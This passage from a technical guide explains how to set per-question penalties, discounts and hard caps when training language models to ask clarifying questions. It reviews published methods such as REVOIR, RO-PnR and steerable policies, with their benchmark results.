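Here t is the number of turns the model takes to reach a correct answer. A correct answer earns 1 on turn one, 0.63 on turn two, 0.50 on turn three and 0.43 on turn four. A conversation that never reaches a correct answer earns nothing.

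If a model trained with this reward used its early turns for questions, the reward it lost by asking would depend on its chance of success. In the earlier example, an immediate answer has an expected reward of 0.55. One question raises the chance of success to 80% but multiplies the reward by 0.63, which gives an expected reward of only 0.50, so the model does better by guessing. The question would have to raise the chance of success to about 87% to match the expected reward of guessing. If the model already succeeds more than 63% of the time without asking, no single question can increase its expected reward, even one that guarantees success.

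The same discount is lenient on hard requests. Because only the proportional improvement matters, raising success from 10% to 16% is enough to justify a question. With a subtracted penalty, a gain of 0.06 justifies a question only if α is below 0.06, regardless of the starting success rate.

The difference is largest in conversations that fail. A user who answers five questions and then gets a wrong result has lost the most time, yet the shrinking reward gives that conversation zero, the same as a wrong answer given at once. Subtracting 0.1 per question would give −0.5, which is closer to the user's experience. But when every attempt in a GRPO group fails, the subtracted penalty favours quick failures over slow ones, as Zeng and colleagues' effort charge does. Under the shrinking reward, every attempt in such a group gets zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

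Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems and prompted it to reflect and try again after each wrong answer. Training over several turns with an undiscounted reward made the model worse at solving a problem in one turn. Shrinking the reward with each extra turn made this decline smaller, which suggests that discounting encourages earlier answers. However, the study didn't involve questions to a user, and the problems contained all the information needed to solve them. An extra turn gave the model another attempt, whereas a clarifying question can provide information that the model has no other way to learn.

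### A standard for the right decision

A developer who sets α also needs some way to judge whether the trained model asks at the right moments. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, offer one in REVOIR, a method that estimates δ separately for each request and involves no training. In their question-answering test it works as follows:

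1. A language model lists five things that the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
2. It drafts an answer and scores the draft against each meaning. The weighted average, minus any cost to the user, is the value of acting.
3. It proposes five questions, and for each one it simulates the reply that a user with each meaning would give.
4. After each simulated reply it updates the weights, drafts a new answer and scores that. The average, minus the cost of reading the question and writing the reply, is the value of asking.
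5. It asks the best question if the value of asking is higher than the value of acting, and otherwise answers.

REVOIR applies the break-even rule with an explicit estimate on each side. It differs from the common approach of asking until the model is sure what the user means, because it gives no value to a question that wouldn't change the answer, even one that removes a great deal of uncertainty.

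Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared the two approaches on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with simulated users and Llama-3.1-8B as the assistant. Across a range of limits on message length, REVOIR reached its best correctness score, 0.553, with 5.6 questions per conversation. A version that valued questions only by how much uncertainty they removed asked up to 9.1 questions and never scored above 0.540. A method that generated 20 candidate responses at each step and chose among them scored higher than REVOIR, reaching 0.564 with 5.6 questions, but it used more than three times as much text.

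REVOIR at its tightest setting scored 0.537 after an average of 1.94 questions, compared with 0.495 for answering directly, a gain of only about 0.022 per question. If each question's burden on the user is valued at more than that, answering directly is better than REVOIR at that setting. REVOIR's cost function did not discourage such questions, because it counted words and gave short messages no penalty.

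The results were stronger on ADAPT, a simulated household where an assistant cooks for a person with hidden preferences. With profiles of other users as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences after 2.0 questions. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 43% after 9.5, and one that always asked satisfied 51% after 22.4. The penalty per question was only 0.0005, so even 22 questions would have added up to a penalty of about 0.01. REVOIR stopped after two mainly because its estimate of the benefit of a third was low, which suggests that a good estimate of δ can limit questions more than a high α.

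### When the user can correct the answer

Most training setups end the conversation when the model answers, but many real users can reply that the answer missed the point, and the model can try again. REVOIR's value of acting therefore includes the expected value of another attempt after a correction.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the model is 60% sure of the user's meaning, and a question would settle it at a penalty of 0.05. If the conversation ends with the answer, the expected reward is 0.60 for guessing and 0.95 for asking. If the user can correct a wrong answer at a penalty of 0.05, the expected reward for guessing rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.98. Asking is now worse because its penalty always applies, while the correction penalty applies only in the 40% of cases where the guess is wrong. If the mistake is more serious, such as an email sent to the wrong person, and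 correcting it carries a penalty of 0.5, the expected reward for guessing falls to 0.80 and asking is better again.

REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. At the tightest message limit, the average fell from 1.94 to 1.00, and correctness rose from 0.537 to 0.564. However, users also made 1.25 corrections on average, so their total clarifications rose from 1.94 to 2.24. At every looser limit the total fell, for example from 5.57 to 3.85 at the loosest. A standard prompted agent asked more questions when users could make corrections, 4.45 compared with 3.80.

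Easy correction helps only if the user notices the mistake. The Pacific user who received the figure for the wrong year had no reason to object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated user had the intended meaning to check each answer against, but still accepted 7 of the 15 answers that human readers found unsatisfactory. For a product where users can easily spot and fix errors, a developer should let the simulated user make corrections during training and penalize the model for them, because otherwise training will overstate the gain from asking first.

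REVOIR is useful for checking a trained model because the developer can run both on the same requests and examine the cases where their results differ. But its estimates depend on a language model's guesses about what users mean and how they will reply. It also looks only one question ahead, so it would undervalue the opening question in the flight example.

### Weighing gain against cost at each turn

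Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, build a similar comparison into training. Their method, RO-PnR, teaches an assistant to respond to health misinformation on social media. At each turn the assistant either asks the user a question or gives its final correction. It should ask when

expected final quality after asking − quality of replying now > c × n

where n is the number of questions asked so far and c is 0.01. Quality runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the correction suits the user. After three questions, another must promise an improvement of more than 0.03.

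This threshold rises during the conversation, whereas a fixed α keeps it constant because penalties for earlier questions don't affect whether the next one is worthwhile. A rising threshold makes sense if a fourth question bothers users more than a first. Song and colleagues didn't measure whether it does, and they acknowledge that their penalty is a coarse stand-in for mental effort.

Training on separate decisions also addresses a weakness of rewards for whole conversations. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) points out that GDPO can't identify which turns contributed to a success. A single GRPO score per conversation has the same limitation, because a useless question gets as much credit as a useful one in the same conversation. Song and colleagues generate several conversations for each post and type of user, and split them into individual turns. They score an immediate reply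 by its quality and a question by the best result that any continuation reached. They first train the model to imitate good conversations, then use GRPO to compare asking with replying at matching points.

The rule is based on the average score of the continuations, and using the best score instead overstates the value of asking. If three continuations score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, their average is 0.70, so a model that could score 0.72 by replying now should do so. Using the best continuation would make asking look better by 0.08, which is eight times c.

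Song and colleagues tested RO-PnR on three datasets with three base models, using simulated users and a language model as judge. RO-PnR averaged about 3.5 to 3.8 turns, compared with 5 for an assistant that asked a fixed number of questions. After the penalty for turns, its quality score was 0.71 to 0.73, against 0.68 to 0.72 for the fixed-question assistant. These quality gaps are small, and the penalty barely affects them, since five turns lowered the score by only about 0.01. In one of the nine comparisons, an assistant that asked only when unsure of the user's state scored slightly higher than RO-PnR (0.74 against 0.73) and used 2.0 turns instead of 3.6.

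They also varied c on one base model:

| c | Average turns | Quality before costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.83 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| 0.03 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.71 |

Introducing a small cost made a large difference, but then raising it fivefold made little. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is stable across reasonable values of c. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would produce roughly the same pattern, since it makes the presence of a cost matter more than its size. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The break-even rule also doesn't explain the low quality at c = 0, because free questions should lengthen a conversation without making its result worse.

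Another test replaced the expected final quality with the improvement after the user's next reply. The assistant then stopped after 2.0 turns on average, and quality fell from 0.72 to 0.60. Much of a question's value appeared later in the conversation, so estimating δ from the next reply alone will give too low a value.

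## Varying the penalty and reading the results

Forcing an untrained model to ask questions gives a first estimate of α, but the gain from asking changes as the model learns. To find out what a penalty does in practice, a developer runs a sweep, training the model at several values of α and comparing the results.

### Designing the sweep

Forcing the untrained model to ask a question raised its score on ambiguous Pacific requests by about 10 points out of 100. A sweep on that data could use penalties of 0, 3, 7, 10, 15 and 30. Most are near 10 because the model's behaviour should change most there.

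The run with zero penalty separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of training. Reinforcement learning usually makes a model better at the task, and if the comparison were with the untrained model, that improvement would be mistaken for an effect of the penalty. Rajput and Vogelstein trained a coding model under various limits on its average number of questions. The loosest limits never restricted its questions, but the models trained under them still scored higher than the untrained model.

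A sweep should include middle values because accuracy may not rise or fall steadily as the penalty increases. *CRISP* (2026) trains a search agent, which does not question a user, and penalises unneeded search steps at strengths of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. Accuracy was highest at 0.7, a setting that a sweep of only the two extremes would have missed. At 0.5 the agent kept taking redundant steps and failed most often, while at 1.0 it took the fewest steps but began to skip some that were needed to gather evidence. *CRISP* compares the three agents after equal amounts of training, as any sweep should, because a model with more training has had longer to respond to its penalty.

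A penalty of 0.1 per question is mild if the agent can ask two questions and severe if it can ask twenty, so sweeps on different tasks are hard to compare. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trains agents to consult a stronger model and penalizes them for doing so, expresses the penalty as a share of the reward for solving a task. A penalty of 0.5 deducts about half that reward from an agent that consults at every opportunity, so an agent with five opportunities loses 0.1 for each consultation.

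Two runs with the same α can also produce different models, because training involves random choices. Rajput and Vogelstein trained twice at three of their limits. With the limit set at an average of 0.5 questions per conversation, the two models scored 68.3 and 71.9 out of 100. With the limit at 1.0, they scored 77.8 and 76.4, and asked an average of 0.86 and 1.07 questions. The better model at 1.0 beat the better model at 0.75 by only 1.7 points, about the same as the gap between the two runs at 1.0, so a single run at each limit could easily have put the two limits in the wrong order. Their small training batches probably added to the variation. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which trains models to ask questions on Pacific and a second dataset, reports one run per setting. A developer who can do only a few runs would probably learn more from repeating the values near break-even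 than from adding new ones.

The simulated user should stay the same throughout the sweep. Zhang and colleagues tested their memory check, which screens questions against the user's earlier answers, on GPT-6 Astra with a limit of one question. The check raised the task reward by 11.7 points when simulated users disclosed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. A difference that large between simulated users could easily hide the effect of α. After the sweep, testing the chosen model with a different simulator is useful. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (2026) uses Qwen3-8B as the user in training and GPT-4o in evaluation.

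Any hard cap should also stay fixed. With a cap of one question, the runs at α = 0 and α = 3 may look identical only because neither model can ask a second question.

### What to report at each value

For each α, the developer needs the task score, the mean number of questions per conversation, and the ask rates on ambiguous and on clear requests.

A model that tires the user can still rank well on task score alone. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Llama 4 Scout and K2Think V2 identified the user's meaning reasonably often but earned low rewards because their costs and penalties were high. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash earned high rewards with low costs.

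The number of questions per conversation measures the burden on the user better than the user involvement rate, which *Behavioral Agentic Optimization* reports. That rate is the share of the agent's actions that involve the user. If two of an agent's ten actions involve the user, the rate is 20%. If the agent then takes ten more actions on its own, the rate falls to 10%, although the user has done the same amount of work.

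An average over all requests can hide whether a model asks more often when a request is ambiguous. Suppose half of the requests are ambiguous. One model asks about 60% of the ambiguous requests and none of the clear ones, while another asks about 30% of each. Both ask in 30% of conversations, but only the first asks more often when the request is ambiguous. Measuring this difference requires clear requests in the test data. Rajput and Vogelstein's benchmark, HumanEvalComm, contains only programming tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory instructions, so it can't show how often their models would ask about a clear task.

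*Abstain-R1* (2026) shows the effect in a related problem, training a model to decline questions that have no answer. It tests penalties of 0, 0.5 and 1 for declining answerable questions. With no penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best, but it declined so many answerable ones that its accuracy on them dropped sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer needless refusals than 0.5, and performance on unanswerable questions stayed strong. A single average over both kinds of question would have made these changes harder to see.

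When a task needs several details, a model can ask at the right moment and still miss most of them. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) therefore measures recall, the share of expected questions that the agent asked, and precision, the share of its questions that were expected. If a task needs four details and the agent asks five questions, three of them expected, its recall is 75% and its precision is 60%. Agents that completed their tasks had a recall of 100% and a precision of 80% to 91%. Perfect recall is to be expected if a task can't succeed without the details, but even these agents asked some questions they didn't need.

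### Trade-off curves and dominance

A developer can plot each run as a point, with questions per conversation on the horizontal axis and task score on the vertical axis, and join the points to get the trade-off curve. Runs with a low α usually lie towards the right because the model asks more questions. The curve tends to flatten there, as it did across Rajput and Vogelstein's seven budgets.

In Rajput and Vogelstein's definition, one policy dominates another if it scores higher and asks fewer questions. A developer can discard a dominated policy without knowing how much a question inconveniences the user. Their two models trained at an average limit of 0.75 questions scored about 76 and 75 while asking an average of 0.78 and 0.72 questions. Both dominated the untrained model, which scored 69 with 0.86 questions, though an untrained model is easy to beat. In conversations where both the trained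 and the untrained model asked exactly one question, the trained one still scored 7 points higher, so better questions or better code must account for some of the gain.

If one policy scores higher but also asks more, the choice depends on how much a question costs the user. The two policies are equally good at the price

(difference in score) ÷ (difference in questions)

Zhang and colleagues report task reward and attention cost separately because users differ in how much reward they would give up to avoid a unit of attention cost, and the developer doesn't know that amount in advance. Removing the three-question limit on their customer-service agents raised reward by 1.8 points for each extra unit of attention cost. A user who would give up more than about 1.8 points to avoid a unit is therefore better off with the limit.

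The curve should include the score with no questions, since models start from different levels. In Zhang and colleagues' telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9 points.

Comparing policies that use the same amount of the user's attention can also explain a difference in score. At the same question limits, Zhang and colleagues' agent with the memory check earned slightly less reward than the agent without it, 43.9 against 44.7, and used 12.7% less of the user's attention. They then compared it with an agent without the check that used the same amount of attention on average. The agent with the check now scored 0.2 points higher, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.8, so its lower reward in the first comparison came from asking less rather than from asking worse questions.

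A curve can have gaps that no value of α will fill. Suppose a model scores 50 with no questions, 54 with one and 70 with two, because the task needs both details. Asking one question beats asking none only if α is below 4, and beats asking two only if α is above 16. No penalty meets both conditions, so training at more values of α wouldn't produce a model that asks once. The best policy jumps from two questions to none at α = 10.

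### Why the penalised reward cannot rank the runs

Training software reports the reward after the penalty, and each run calculates it with a different α, so the run with the highest reported reward is not necessarily the best. For example, model X, trained at α = 2, might score 64 with 0.8 questions per conversation, while model Y, trained at α = 20, scores 60 with 0.2.

| Price per question used for scoring | Model X | Model Y |
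|---|---|---|
| Each model's own training penalty | 62.4 | 56.0 |
| 2 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| 5 | 60.0 | 59.0 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 20 | 48.0 | 56.0 |

By their own training rewards, X wins easily. At a common price, X is better below 6.7 and Y is better above it.

Comparing runs by training reward always favours lower penalties. A policy that behaves the same way would earn at least as much reward at α = 0 as at α = 20, because its questions would not be penalised. If every run found the best policy for its penalty, no run could earn more than the one at α = 0, and choosing by training reward would defeat the purpose of the sweep.

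Scoring every run with the same penalty avoids the problem. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which tests navigation agents that can ask about their destination, sets a fixed weight for each of four question types and applies the same weights to every method. It calculates the scores after the tests from stored counts of each type. A developer can also use these counts to rescore the same conversations with different penalties and see whether the ranking depends on the penalty.

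### One model for many prices

A sweep is expensive, since each of Rajput and Vogelstein's ten training runs took about 11 hours on two data-centre GPUs. It also produces a separate model for each price, although a driver and someone at a desk may want different behaviour from the same product. Berant and colleagues instead train one model that reads the price in its prompt and adjusts. They call it a steerable policy. Its reward is

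R = accuracy − α × questions − β × words in the final answer

Accuracy is the word-overlap score, from 0 to 100. The penalty per question, α, is 0, 2 or 20, and the penalty per word, β, is 0.1, 0.7 or 5, which makes nine combinations. At the highest word penalty, a five-word answer loses 25 points. The prompt contains the formula, the two penalties, some worked examples and an instruction to choose the action with the highest expected reward.

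The model can ask one question or none, then give either one answer or several for different meanings of the request, so a conversation can follow four sequences of moves. In each round of training, Berant and colleagues draw the penalties at random for each of the 192 conversations on a request, so each combination of penalties gets about 21 conversations. They discard conversations with very low accuracy. Then, for each request and combination of penalties, they pick the sequence with the highest average reward and fine-tune the model on the best conversations that follow it, with the penalties included in the prompt.

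Training on the same request can therefore teach a model different behaviour under different penalties. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. Either answer takes one word, an answer covering both takes ten, and a clarifying question always reveals the meaning. At α = 2 and β = 5, asking scores highest with 93, against 50 for listing both answers and an average of 45 for guessing. At α = 20 and β = 0.1, listing both scores highest with 99, against 79.9 for asking and an average of 49.9 for guessing.

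Training ran for three rounds, starting from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. Results improved with each round, except on Pacific, where the third round was slightly worse than the second.

Berant and colleagues also tried training on the single best conversation for each request, without averaging. On Pacific this made little difference after one round, with a reward of 44.8 on ambiguous requests instead of 45.8. On their other dataset, AmbigQA, the reward fell from 2.0 to −11.5 while accuracy rose slightly, from 17.3 to 18.4, so the penalties doubled from about 15 points to 30. Under the argument about lucky guesses, the model should have asked too little, but its combined penalty for questions and words was too high.

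### Results on Pacific and AmbigQA

AmbigQA contains general-knowledge questions, such as when the telephone company Frontier took over Verizon in California. The model has to answer them from memory, while on Pacific it can look at the accounts. In both tables, each cell shows the result on ambiguous requests, then on clear ones, averaged over the nine penalty combinations.

**Pacific**

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy | Asked a question (%) | Gave several answers (%) |
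|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prices in prompt | 11.5 / 42.4 | 55.3 / 69.5 | 18.0 / 4.8 | 47.2 / 19.2 |
| Untrained, reasons before acting | 33.0 / 52.1 | 50.0 / 68.4 | 16.5 / 4.9 | 16.2 / 7.2 |
| Always answers at once | 42.4 / 56.9 | 52.3 / 71.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Always asks | 45.5 / 46.9 | 62.7 / 68.9 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Always gives several answers | −21.4 / −4.0 | 54.6 / 63.3 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
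| Always asks, then gives several | −16.2 / −22.3 | 56.7 / 57.8 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 13.6 / 41.8 | 57.6 / 72.6 | 14.3 / 4.7 | 44.8 / 24.0 |
| Steerable policy | 54.3 / 65.7 | 65.7 / 79.5 | 42.9 / 20.6 | 14.6 / 9.3 |
| Steerable policy with the best moves known | 65.2 / 71.0 | 73.9 / 83.6 | 43.5 / 15.6 | 14.1 / 9.4 |

**AmbigQA**

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy | Asked a question (%) | Gave several answers (%) |
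|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, prices in prompt | −34.5 / −15.0 | 16.2 / 33.1 | 66.8 / 64.8 | 63.9 / 58.1 |
| Untrained, reasons before acting | −20.1 / −5.0 | 16.4 / 29.1 | 53.9 / 48.3 | 50.5 / 49.5 |
| Always answers at once | 1.3 / 26.7 | 14.3 / 35.6 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Always asks | −9.6 / 8.9 | 16.3 / 31.9 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Always gives several answers | −46.5 / −25.4 | 15.7 / 33.8 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
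| Always asks, then gives several | −50.6 / −35.3 | 16.9 / 32.3 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Fine-tuned on direct answers | 3.6 / 31.0 | 16.4 / 39.7 | 8.8 / 2.3 | 10.0 / 4.6 |
| Steerable policy | 6.6 / 31.4 | 19.9 / 41.3 | 40.3 / 26.5 | 18.2 / 14.0 |
| Steerable policy with the best moves known | 15.8 / 42.1 | 23.1 / 48.7 | 35.8 / 20.0 | 11.1 / 10.3 |

Penalised reward is a fair way to rank the policies here because each faced the same nine combinations of penalties. Excluding the version that knew the best moves, the steerable policy had the highest reward and accuracy on both datasets. On ambiguous Pacific requests, it was also more accurate than the policy that always asked, with fewer than half as many questions.

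On AmbigQA, the steerable policy had only a small advantage over simple fine-tuning. The model trained only on direct answers came within 3 points of the steerable policy's reward on ambiguous questions and within half a point on clear ones. The 95% intervals for the steerable policy's results extend at most about a point either way, but Berant and colleagues computed them by resampling the test results, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

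Some of the improvement came from better wording rather than better decisions about when to ask. When the model was trained only on whether to ask or answer, and not on the text of its questions and answers, its accuracy on ambiguous Pacific requests after one round was 50.8, compared with 62.4 for the full method.

The steerable policy asked clarifying questions on 20.6% of clear Pacific requests, up from 4.8% before training. Questions carried no penalty in a third of the conversations, so this isn't necessarily over-asking. The version with access to the best moves asked on 15.6% of the same requests.

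### Testing the break-even rule

The policies that always answer and always ask give the untrained model's gain from asking:

| Requests | Answer at once | Ask first | Gain (δ) | Prices at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific, ambiguous | 52.25 | 62.70 | +10.45 | 0 and 2 |
| Pacific, clear | 71.52 | 68.85 | −2.67 | None |
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 14.33 | 16.30 | +1.97 | 0 |
| AmbigQA, clear | 35.58 | 31.86 | −3.72 | None |

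On ambiguous Pacific requests, the gain of 10.45 exceeds a penalty of 2 but not one of 20. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the gain is just under 2. Knowing what the user means doesn't help much when the model doesn't know the answer. In the first round of training, Berant and colleagues discarded the 66% of AmbigQA conversations that fell below an accuracy of 10, while on Pacific only 25% fell below a stricter threshold of 40.

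The per-word penalty, β, makes asking on AmbigQA even less worthwhile. The average rewards imply that the untrained model's answers were about three words longer when it asked a question first. At β = 0.7, three extra words lower the reward by about 2 points, which cancels the gain from asking. Asking therefore raised the average reward only when questions carried no penalty and β was 0.1. On Pacific, answers were about the same length whether or not the model asked.

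These averages assume the model asks about every request, but a trained model can choose when to ask. With a penalty of 20, the steerable policy still asked in 18% of AmbigQA conversations. A question may be worth more than 20 points on some requests, and training also improved the questions. When a user wanted to know about Frontier and Verizon, the model before training asked whether they meant a specific year or a general timeframe. After training, it asked whether they meant the purchase of Verizon's landline business. However, a test of individual decisions showed that some of the remaining questions were mistakes.

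### Responses to stated prices

A model that accounts for the penalties should ask less as α rises. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which each model asked a question.

| Model and data | α = 0 | α = 2 | α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted, AmbigQA | 23.6 | 34.2 | 49.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted, AmbigQA | 33.9 | 29.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, steerable policy, AmbigQA | 54.8 | 42.7 | 18.3 |
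| Gemma 2 2B, prompted, Pacific | 19.8 | 17.9 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, prompted to reason first, Pacific | 36.8 | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steerable policy, Pacific | 35.4 | 29.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B, prompted, Pacific | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B, steerable policy, Pacific | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.5 |

Stating the penalties in the prompt mostly failed to steer models without training. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked twice as often at a penalty of 20 as at no penalty. The untrained Gemma 2 9B also asked more on AmbigQA as the penalty rose. On Pacific, how often it asked or gave several answers didn't change with the penalties, even when it reasoned about the expected reward before acting. Gemini 3 Flash adjusted in the right direction, but it gave several answers so often (58% of the time even at a penalty of 5 points per word) that its reward on ambiguous questions was −19.9, against 6.6 for the much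 smaller steerable policy. Both Gemini models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle stated penalties better.

A model can respond to the penalty in the right direction and still ask too few questions. The trained Qwen 3 4B asked less as the penalty rose, but even with no penalty it asked in only 6% of conversations.

Overall ask rates can also look sensible when individual decisions are wrong. For each request, Berant and colleagues checked whether the model's usual behaviour changed in the same way as the best sequence of moves, which could gain or lose a question when α rose from 0 to 20. On Pacific, the steerable policy made 62% of the changes it should have made, and 58% of the changes it did make were right. On AmbigQA, the figures were 45% and 49%. The untrained model without reasoning made only 2% of the changes it should have made on Pacific and 3% on AmbigQA. Reasoning before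 acting raised these shares to 3% on Pacific and 29% on AmbigQA. The steerable policy responded less well to the penalty on words, making only 14% of the right changes on Pacific and 9% on AmbigQA when β rose from 0.1 to 5.

Berant and colleagues also tested penalties that the model had never seen in training. As α rose, the model's ask rate fell smoothly, and its rates at the new penalties lay between those at the neighbouring trained ones. The share of conversations with several answers followed the same pattern as β rose. A product could therefore offer penalties between 0 and 20 without retraining the model. However, they varied each penalty only while the other was at its highest value. A smooth average also doesn't show that the model picked the right requests to ask about.

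### Limits of the experiment

Each conversation has at most one question, so the experiment can't show how a penalty affects a second or third question, or whether the model would repeat itself. The comparisons also don't include models trained for a single penalty value, so it is unclear whether making a model steerable reduces its performance.

Both datasets consist of questions with short answers and a known list of meanings. Berant and colleagues also filtered AmbigQA by checking that models agreed with people about which questions were ambiguous, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. Measuring accuracy by word overlap also gives partial credit to wrong answers. In the Frontier example, the trained model answered April 1, 2017 instead of April 1, 2016. Two of the three words match, which earns about 67 points even though the year is wrong.

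The experimenters also chose every penalty. They suggest inferring penalties from users' preferences or feedback but leave that to future work. The results therefore show that a model can adjust to a given penalty, but not what penalty any user would set.

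## Setting a hard cap on questions

With a penalty alone, a model can maximize its reward by asking far more questions than a user will tolerate. Suppose a success is worth 1, the penalty per question (α) is 0.05, and the model starts with a 10% chance of success that rises by six points with each question. Its expected reward is highest if it asks fifteen questions. A hard cap of three prevents this, however ambiguous the request is and however badly the model has learned.

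A cap gives the model no reason to stop below the limit, so it will ask another question even if the answer would only raise its chance of success from 98% to 99%. Without an effort penalty, Zeng and colleagues' writing assistant used all six of its turns in every conversation.

Announcing a cap can lead to more questions. When Zhang and colleagues told shopping agents that they could ask up to three questions, the agents took up 10% more of the user's attention than with no limit. The limit itself can only block questions, so Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to mentioning it in the agents' instructions.

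### What happens at the limit

The developer has to decide what happens when a model tries to ask a question after reaching the cap. The training program can end the conversation with a reward of zero, require a final answer, or refuse the question and let the model continue.

Suppose an agent has one question left while exchanging a lamp for a customer who has bought two. If it acts without asking, it succeeds half the time. If it asks which lamp the customer means, the reply is enough to complete the exchange in 70% of conversations. In the other 30%, the agent then finds that the lamp is out of stock in the original colour and needs to ask about colours too.

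| Rule at the limit | What happens in the other 30% | Expected reward after asking | Gain from the last question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation ends with zero | The agent asks about colours and earns nothing | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The agent must answer | It picks a colour and is right half the time | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| The program refuses and work continues | It checks past orders, picks a colour and is right 80% of the time | 0.94 | 0.44 |

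With a penalty of 0.25 per question, the agent should ask about the lamp if it can then answer or keep working, but not if it will ask again and lose all its reward.

Even when asking again earns a reward of zero, an agent can learn to pick a colour instead and earn 0.85. But until it learns this, training discourages everything it did in the failed conversations, including the useful question about the lamp. If the cap varies between conversations, the prompt has to state it so that the agent can tell which question is its last.

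A reward of zero can also be too high. At α = 0.1, a wrong answer after two questions earns −0.2, so a model with less than a 20% chance of being right would do better to ask a third question and have the program end the conversation with a reward of zero. The training reward in *When and What to Ask* avoids this problem. On the last allowed turn, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses 1 and another question loses 2, so even a wrong answer scores higher than asking.

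The same reward deducts 2 for answering before the last turn, and the published formula makes no exception for a model that already has all the details it needs. If the training program applies the formula literally, the model has to keep asking questions until its last turn to avoid the penalty, so the cap becomes the number of questions it must ask.

A hard cap needs a rule for agents that keep asking questions after they reach the limit. In customer support, Zhang and colleagues first withhold the question and tell the agent to proceed with the information it has. After two more attempts, the agent receives a fixed reply that the user has no time for more questions. If it still persists, the program tells the user that the agent can't make further progress. Across three GPT models, the rate of these final messages was 6.2% with a limit of one question and 2.6% with a limit of three. In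 training, a small deduction for each refused question would probably teach the model to stop asking once it reaches the limit.

### Training cost and a different cap in use

A cap also limits the compute used in training. Each question adds two model calls to a simulated conversation, one to write the question and one to write the user's reply. With one more call for the final answer, a conversation with one question takes three calls and a conversation with twenty takes 41. Later calls also use more compute because the models have more text to process. GRPO can't compare the conversations in a group until they have all finished, so one long conversation can delay the whole group. With a cap of three questions, and an answer required after them, no conversation takes more than seven calls.

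A model trained under one cap may do badly under another. For example, the flight request lacks a date and a destination, and the model succeeds 10% of the time with one detail and 90% with both. Under a cap of two, the model can learn to ask for the date and then the destination. If the product allows only one question, the model asks for the date and fails 90% of the time. Training under a cap of one would have favoured asking for both details in one message.

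A model trained with a cap of one question has had no practice in choosing a second, so if the cap is raised after training, the model may ignore the extra allowance or use it poorly. If the product needs to offer several limits, the developer could draw the cap at random for each training conversation and state it in the prompt, as Berant and colleagues do with penalties.

### Caps in published work

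Su and colleagues' limit of 30 turns was so loose that it mainly stopped conversations that had gone wrong. Caps in language-model research are usually much tighter. *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives every conversation the same length.

| Work | Limit | Used for | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
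| Berant and colleagues | One question | Training | Requests typically have one point of ambiguity |
| *When and What to Ask* | A maximum number of turns, with an answer required on the last | Training and evaluation | To avoid "degenerate conversations" |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Exactly three turns | Training | Follows an established evaluation protocol |
| Zhang and colleagues, customer service | One, two or three messages that ask something | Evaluation only | Agents without a limit sent 2.84 on average |
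| Zhang and colleagues, research tasks | One to eight messages that ask something | Evaluation only | Users held many more hidden details, and computing power was limited |

### Conversations of fixed length

Mukherjee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on science, database and mathematics problems. For each problem they sampled three conversations of three turns each, and GPT-4o rated every conversation. They then trained the model to imitate all the conversations, weighting each by its rating, whereas self-training on the best conversations discards the rest. A variant subtracts the problem's average rating from each rating and divides by the standard deviation, as GRPO does.

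A penalty per question couldn't change the ranking of these conversations, since they all have the same length. The developer therefore doesn't need to set a penalty, but the model can learn only what to write in each turn, not when to stop.

For conversations of variable length, Mukherjee and colleagues propose multiplying the reward by γⁿ, where n is the number of questions and γ is between 0 and 1, so that the agent doesn't "ask clarifying questions forever". With γ at 0.9, a question has to raise the expected quality of the answer by about 11% to be worth asking. Multiplying also suits the basic version of their method, whose derivation requires nonnegative rewards, because subtracting a penalty could make the reward for a failed conversation negative.

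However, the experiments provide little evidence about clarifying questions. The simulated user followed a script, posing the problem, encouraging the model to think further, and asking for a final answer. These messages contained no new information about what the user wanted, and in the published examples the model's turns are attempted answers.

On a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 38% to 80% after training with the variant that standardises ratings. Some of this gain may come from stating the answer clearly, since GPT-4o's rating of the model's accuracy rose only from 7.3 to 8.1 out of 10. In a published example, GPT-4o criticised the untrained model for not explicitly giving its final choice.

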